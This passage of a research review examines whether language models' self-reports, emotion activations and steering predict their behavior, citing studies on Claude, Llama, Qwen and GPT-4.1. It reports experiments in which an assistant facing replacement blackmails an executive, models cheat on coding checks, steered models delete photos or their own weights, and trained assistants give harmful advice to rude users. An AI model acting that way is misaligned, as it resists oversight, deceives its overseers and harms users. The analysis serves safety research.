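The effect of post-training seems to depend on the method. The Centaur study also tested versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for following instructions, reasoning or a mix of skills including role-play, and none predicted people's choices better than the base model. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary instruction tuning made models worse at matching distributions of answers, most of them from people. An alternative method that trains models to cover a range of answers did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about as well in 10 and worse in one. Post-training therefore does not have to reduce the fit to human answers, but the usual methods are not designed to preserve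 it.

### What a successful prediction shows

A model can score well on predicting human choices without relying on knowledge of psychology. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and when they were replaced with an instruction to answer "J" every time. When the text contained only the sequence of choices, Centaur still did better on two of them.

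In these cases, Centaur was probably using regularities in the sequence, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. It also used information about the task, since it predicted best with the full, correct text. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models on some other tasks when it could not see the earlier choices. But the Centaur study found that Centaur matched such models in two experiments on gambling and delayed rewards, even when it predicted each response separately.

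Some of the information may also come from descriptions of the experiments in the training text, since many of the tasks are famous. The Centaur study found no signs that Llama had memorized the Psych-101 transcripts, but this check doesn't cover articles that describe the typical results.

Descriptions of the experiments in the pretraining text don't easily explain why base models predict people's choices better than their post-trained versions do, since both learned from the same text. Those descriptions might partly explain why newer base models do better than older ones, if the newer models' training data include more psychology.

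A model can learn to predict a human bias without sharing it. If a transcript shows someone turning down five good gambles, a model can predict that they will turn down a sixth, and so could a psychologist who isn't averse to risk. Whether an assistant shows the bias in its own answers is a separate question. The distinction is less clear for a base model, because its answers are always predictions of how some text continues.

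An average over millions of responses can't show which human patterns a model has learned. To test for the certainty effect, a researcher could write new lottery problems, each in one version with a sure prize and one without, and present each version as the first problem in a transcript. Certainty might raise the base model's probability of choosing that prize by about as much as it raises the share of people who choose it, and raise it most on the problems where people's choices change most. That result could not come from habits the model inferred from a participant's earlier choices, or from memory of the original problem.

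## Testing whether the structure predicts what the model does

A model that predicts people's choices well may still behave differently itself. Three kinds of evidence can show that a psychological structure matters for a model's own behavior. The weakest is that the model's description of itself predicts what it does, for example if models that call themselves agreeable give in to users more often. Stronger evidence is that an activation predicts behavior, for example if a model avoids tasks that activate its "hostile" direction, but something else in the prompt could cause both. The strongest evidence is that changing the activation changes the behavior.

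### Self-descriptions before and after tuning

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One measures the Big Five, and the other measures self-regulation, or how well people control themselves and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three settings for the randomness of its output.

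The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied less on all six scales except agreeableness.

The relations between the scales were also more human-like after post-training. In people, self-regulation tends to go with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. In the post-trained models, all five traits predicted self-regulation, and only neuroticism predicted less of it. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted it reliably, about 60 percent as strongly as in the post-trained models.

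Han and colleagues take this to mean that tuning consolidates a personality profile, but a tendency to give flattering answers could produce the same pattern. If a model claims good qualities more readily in some runs than in others, its scores on all the desirable traits will rise together while its neuroticism score falls. The weaker relations in base models are also hard to interpret, because these models often choose questionnaire answers by the option's letter rather than its content.

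### Comparing self-descriptions with behavior

Han and colleagues then tested the behavior of the six small post-trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not test the behavior of base models.

| Behavior | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones |
| Stereotyping | Matched names from two social groups with good or bad words |
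| Calibration | Answered factual questions and gave its confidence, to compare with its accuracy |
| Self-consistency | Gave its confidence again when reviewing the answer |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again with a user's opposing opinion in the prompt |

Research on people suggests how each trait should relate to each behavior. For example, agreeable people should be more sycophantic, and people with good self-regulation should take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 percent of the associations between traits and behaviors were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction suggested by the human research, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

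If self-descriptions and behavior were unrelated, about 5 percent of the associations should pass the usual threshold for significance. The higher figure suggests that the questionnaires carry some information about behavior, unless the analysis treated repeated runs of one model as more independent than they are. But researchers can't interpret the scores as they would a person's, because a model's high agreeableness score is about as likely to predict the opposite behavior as the behavior it predicts in people.

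The largest Qwen model, Qwen3 235B, was an exception. Its associations ran in the human direction 82 percent of the time, and it was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50 percent. With twelve independent models, at least one interval would lie entirely above 50 percent by luck about a quarter of the time. But GPT-4o scored 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models scored 43 to 50 percent, so self-descriptions may become more informative in larger models. None of the models was a reasoning model, so the result may not extend to most current assistants.

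The design also made a link hard to find. The analysis compared runs of the same model, which differed only in system prompt, randomness setting and chance. Studies of people compare individuals, who vary far more. A model with a perfectly stable personality would give the same answers in every run, so the analysis would find no link between its scores and its behavior. The psychologist Junhua Dang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even in people, questionnaires only weakly predict behavior on single laboratory tasks.

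These objections weaken the result, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also reports a mismatch between what models say about themselves and what they do.

### Persona prompts

Han and colleagues next tried to change a trait on purpose. They used three published prompting methods to give a model an agreeable persona, then tested whether the model's scores predicted whether the persona was present. In their analysis, a coefficient of β means a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of the persona being present by e^β.

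For self-reported agreeableness, β was about 3.6 to 4.4, so the odds rose by a factor of roughly 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was −.05 to .32, so the odds changed by a factor of .95 to 1.38, and only one of the three prompts had a significant effect. A persona with good self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers without reliably changing risk-taking. It also changed self-reported conscientiousness more than self-reported self-regulation, the trait it was meant to change.

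Persona prompts can therefore produce a convincing questionnaire profile with little effect on a behavior that should go with it. But the sycophancy test measured only whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma. An agreeable persona might make a model warmer or more complimentary without affecting whether it changes its answer.

### Emotion activations and Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues found a much closer relation between activations and choices in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 64 activities in their preference experiment fell into eight groups and ranged from explaining science in simple terms to tedious data entry and helping with crimes. Claude's choices in all 4,032 ordered pairs gave each activity an Elo score R. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that Claude chooses activity A over activity B is

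P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured its activations on the words describing the activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo scores at .71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at −.74.

Harmful activities account for part of this. Claude rejected most of the 16 activities in the "misaligned" and "unsafe" groups, and nearly all of them had negative "blissful" activations. Without those 16, the published scores give a correlation of about .49 for "blissful". The direction still partly predicts Claude's preferences among ordinary tasks, with clear exceptions. Admitting uncertainty had the highest Elo score but almost no "blissful" activation, while working on something boring had fairly high activation and a low score.

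To test whether the directions affect preferences, the researchers added an emotion direction to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" direction raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile." Both score shifts are small compared with the range of scores, from 521 to 2,885, so steering usually could not turn one of Claude's least preferred activities into a favorite.

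Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion correlated at .85 with how well that emotion's activation had predicted preference. The steering was equally strong for every emotion, but its effects differed, in roughly the order predicted from the earlier correlations between activation and preference. This is good evidence that the changes in Claude's choices weren't just a disturbance that any strong steering would cause.

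The results for the 35 emotions are not independent, though. How well an emotion's activation predicted preference correlated strongly with how pleasant Claude rated the emotion (r = .76), and Claude's ratings agreed well with human ones. So a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could explain much of the result, without Claude using distinctions such as the one between "blissful" and "proud".

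The experiment also shows why it is useful to steer as well as measure. The correlations were similar at all the layers the researchers tested, but only steering in the middle layers strongly affected the choice.

One limitation is that these preferences are also self-reports. Claude said which activity it would prefer but never carried one out. The results would be more convincing if Claude had to choose between real tasks and then do the one it chose.

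### Steering and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested behavior that does not depend on what Claude says about itself. In one simulation, an assistant that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model too often recognized the situation as a test, and they counted how often the earlier version resorted to blackmail.

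In another test, the assistant had to write code for a task where no legitimate solution could pass all the required checks. It could say so or cheat by exploiting a quirk of the checks. The table gives the rates for the email scenario and one coding task, with all steering at 5 percent of the typical activation length.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
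| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when steered equally strongly toward it.

Pleasantness alone can't explain the blackmail results, since steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced the blackmail rate. The researchers also steered with directions for situations in which someone hides an emotion, for example by insisting they aren't angry. Steering with these directions had small or insignificant effects, so not every direction related to negative emotion increases blackmail.

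Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. Steering toward "calm" also reduced blackmail and cheating, so its effect on conduct depends on the situation.

Other internal states may also affect what a model does. *World Properties without World Models* cites a report by Tagliabue and colleagues that models steered along their pain direction chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights.

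### Whether Claude normally relies on these directions

Steering shows that a direction can change behavior, but Claude may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes. One check is to compare the strength of the steering with how strongly the direction is present without it. Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude's activations just before it replied to emotionally charged and neutral prompts. For all 171 emotions, the average cosine between the activation and the emotion direction was between −.05 and .05, so an emotion direction accounted for at most about 5 percent of an activation's length on average.

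The steering in the table above is about as strong as the largest of these averages, so it is not far from realistic. The preference experiment used steering ten times as strong and applied it at several layers. Individual prompts can activate a direction more strongly than the average, but the preference shifts may well be larger than any that occur in normal use.

Such strong steering can also change what Claude takes an activity to be. When the "blissful" direction was added at 30 percent of the typical activation length, Claude described defrauding elderly people as "delightful and heartwarming". At 50 percent, the strength used in the preference experiment, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the shift in preferences may therefore come from Claude misunderstanding what the activity is.

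Some evidence suggests that natural activation matters. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the email scenario and ran each 50 times. In versions where Claude blackmailed more often, "desperate" activation tended to be higher and "calm" activation lower before Claude began its reply. But with only six versions, another difference between them could explain the pattern.

Steering away from "desperate" is not a clean test of normal use either, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation well below its usual level. A better test, like the one Xing and colleagues used for emotion recognition, would remove only the part of each activation h that lies along the direction v:

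h ← h − (h · v) v / ‖v‖²

If the blackmail rate fell from 22 percent to near zero after this change, Claude's ordinary activation along the "desperate" direction would be part of the cause of blackmail. If the rate stayed the same, activation along that direction could provoke blackmail but would not be its usual cause.

### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues steered along the two axes they had fitted instead of along individual emotions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 130 emotionally neutral prompts and had a separate model rate the replies from 1 to 5 for valence and arousal. At full strength, steering raised valence by .75 in one direction and lowered it by .73 in the other. Steering toward higher arousal raised it by .50, but steering toward lower arousal reduced it by only .16.

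The valence and arousal axes were not fully separable. Steering arousal barely affected valence, but steering toward positive valence raised arousal by .49, almost as much as steering arousal directly. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the same link between strong valence and high arousal that gives human ratings their V shape.

They then tested how often the model refused harmful requests. Without steering, it refused 86.5 percent. Steering toward lower arousal at a strength of .30 raised the rate to 93.5 percent, and steering toward higher arousal at the same strength lowered it to 59.5 percent. Steering in nine random directions changed the rate by no more than 2 to 3 percentage points.

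The paper also reports much larger effects at a steering strength of .45, but those figures are less informative because arousal steering at that strength made 29 to 71 percent of the replies abnormal. The evidence from Qwen3 14B is cleaner, with fewer than 1 percent abnormal replies. Its refusal rate ranged from 67.0 to 95.5 percent under steering, compared with a baseline of 89.5 percent, though it needed steering about seven times as strong as Llama did.

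The sycophancy test used multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. On political questions, Llama normally agreed with the user 78 percent of the time. Steering toward lower arousal reduced this to 61 percent, and steering toward higher arousal raised it to 84 percent. On philosophical questions, the rate stayed between 65 and 71 percent. Valence had less consistent effects. On questions about language research, steering toward either end of the valence axis reduced agreement.

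These results are hard to reconcile with those from Claude, where steering toward "calm" increased sycophancy. "Calm" is pleasant as well as low in arousal, so its pleasantness might be responsible. The tests also measure different things, since Llama had to choose an opinion, while Claude had to respond to people with implausible beliefs, such as that their paintings predict the future. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, we have no good basis for a general rule about how calmness affects sycophancy.

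### Whether steering only makes certain words likelier

Sun and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for the effect on refusals, which they call lexical mediation. A model's final layer scores each possible next token t by comparing the activation h with a vector u_t for that token. Ignoring the final rescaling, the score is u_t · h. Adding a direction w with strength α therefore changes the score by

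α (u_t · w)

If words typical of refusals, such as "can't", lie toward low arousal, then lowering arousal will make those words more likely. The model may then continue with a refusal because it has started one, without any change in something like a mood or a goal.

Llama's refusals are formulaic. About 77 percent began with "I can't", and none of its other replies did. Steering also shifted the balance between refusal and compliance words at the start of the reply in the direction the explanation predicts.

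The main causal test is less convincing. Sun and colleagues saved the scores of 21 typical refusal and compliance tokens at the start of the reply and reused them at every later step. This cut refusals from 86.5 to 26.0 percent without steering, and from 90.0 to 44.0 percent with mild steering toward lower arousal. Doing the same with 21 random tokens had no effect.

They conclude that the steering effect collapses when these tokens are frozen, but steering raised refusals by 18 percentage points with the tokens frozen, compared with 3.5 points under normal conditions. The saved scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The test does show that Llama needs its usual wording to refuse, but this would be true whatever caused the refusal.

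Lexical mediation also explains Claude's preferences poorly, because Claude answered with "A" or "B" and neither letter is more pleasant than the other. The researchers steered only the words describing the activities, so the effect had to pass through later processing before it reached the answer. The coding results are also hard to explain this way. In the published example, steering toward "desperate" led Claude to cheat, but its text showed no signs of desperation.

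A direction could still directly make some words more likely while also changing how the model evaluates its options. Researchers can reduce the influence of wording by studying choices between neutral labels or actions, as in the preference experiment, instead of replies with a standard opening.

### Changing behavior with stories about people

Researchers can also test the link between psychological knowledge and behavior by changing what the model learns. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them (1.7 percent), the adviser is helpful at first but gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. Nobody insults the adviser in the other stories. All the characters are human.

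The researchers then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations on topics that the stories had not covered. It gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training stories contained no harmful advice, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent. The assistant had therefore learned from people in the stories to respond to insults with harmful advice.

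Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern, but with rude users it sometimes gave harmful advice even without the harmful stories. In those cases, it seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed the advice to please the user. Some harmful replies in this kind of test may therefore be sycophancy rather than retaliation.

A second experiment depended more directly on psychological inference. The training stories described a helper's body language while working on spreadsheets, such as fingers pausing over the keys, but the helper never said they disliked the task and still gave good advice. After training, the assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. It had to infer a preference from the helper's manner and apply it to its own stated choices.

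The assistant also learned more from some characters than from others. Helpful characters in one set of stories started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the assistant tended to talk about bees. When a system prompt gave it an unhelpful persona, it adopted more of the dismissive characters' behavior. A new habit therefore spreads more readily between characters with similar dispositions, which suggests that the model uses what it has learned about traits to determine which characters the habit applies to.

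These experiments changed models that had already gone through post-training, so they don't show that the assistant's original behavior came from stories in its pretraining data. Most of the experiments also trained the model on stories written as replies to user requests for a story, unlike pretraining.

### Which results hold for base models

Most of the evidence about behavior comes from assistants.

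| Finding | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers are stable and coherent | Less so | More so |
| Questionnaire answers predict behavior as in people | Han and colleagues did not test this | About as often as chance in most models |
| Emotion activations predict stated preferences | Yes, in Claude's base model | Yes, in Claude |
| Emotion steering changes stated preferences | Yes, in Claude's base model | Yes, in Claude |
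| Emotion steering changes misconduct or refusal | The studies report no results | Yes, in Claude, Llama and Qwen |
| Characters take on habits from similar people in stories | Yes, after training on the stories | Yes, after training on the stories |

Persona directions also change the stories that base models write, and moral directions change some base models' answers about values. The main evidence for the link between emotion and preference comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who repeated their preference experiment on Claude's base model. The steering effects again matched the correlations closely (r = .87, compared with .85 after post-training). The base model's preferences were weaker than the finished assistant's but mostly similar. The main difference was that post-training greatly reduced the model's preference for misaligned and unsafe activities. For example, being free from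 human oversight scored 1,619 in the base model and 620 in the finished assistant, although the researchers calculated the two scores slightly differently.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion and preference forms largely in pretraining. The result supports this, but the base model had not learned from human text alone. When a user asked how it felt about being deprecated, it described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Its training text must therefore have included material about such assistants, and it could have learned from this which tasks an assistant prefers. Another limitation is that the emotion directions came from the post-trained model.

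Researchers could test whether human writing is enough by running the experiment on an early checkpoint of an open model, using directions from that same checkpoint. The model would not yet have learned to answer as an assistant, so the prompt could ask which activity a character in a story would choose.

### Why activations can succeed where questionnaires fail

Questionnaire answers describe the model in general, while an activation reflects what the model is processing at that moment. In one coding session, Claude's "desperate" activation rose as its solutions kept failing and fell after a dishonest one passed. A questionnaire given before the session could not have measured these changes. If the model has no lasting disposition of the kind the questionnaire is meant to measure, its answers may be consistent and still predict very little about its behavior.

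Post-training also shapes how assistants talk about themselves, so their self-descriptions can differ from the rest of their behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude toward "angry" while it completed a sentence about someone else, it described clenched fists and rage. When they did the same while it completed a sentence about its own feelings, it wrote that it was "functioning properly right now", which a questionnaire would have recorded as calm. The steering made emotion words more likely in both cases, but much less of the emotion appeared in what Claude wrote about itself.

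The contrast between the two methods may be smaller than it appears from these studies. Han and colleagues studied broad personality traits in twelve models, mostly with tasks very different from the questionnaire items. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions in one model and measured activations on the same activities Claude was choosing between. A questionnaire that asked how much Claude would enjoy each activity might have predicted its choices just as well.

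A fair comparison would use the same models, trait and behavior for both methods. For example, researchers could measure agreeableness in many models, first with a questionnaire and then by how strongly an agreeableness direction is active just before each model replies to a user who is wrong. They could then check which measure better predicts how often each model gives in.
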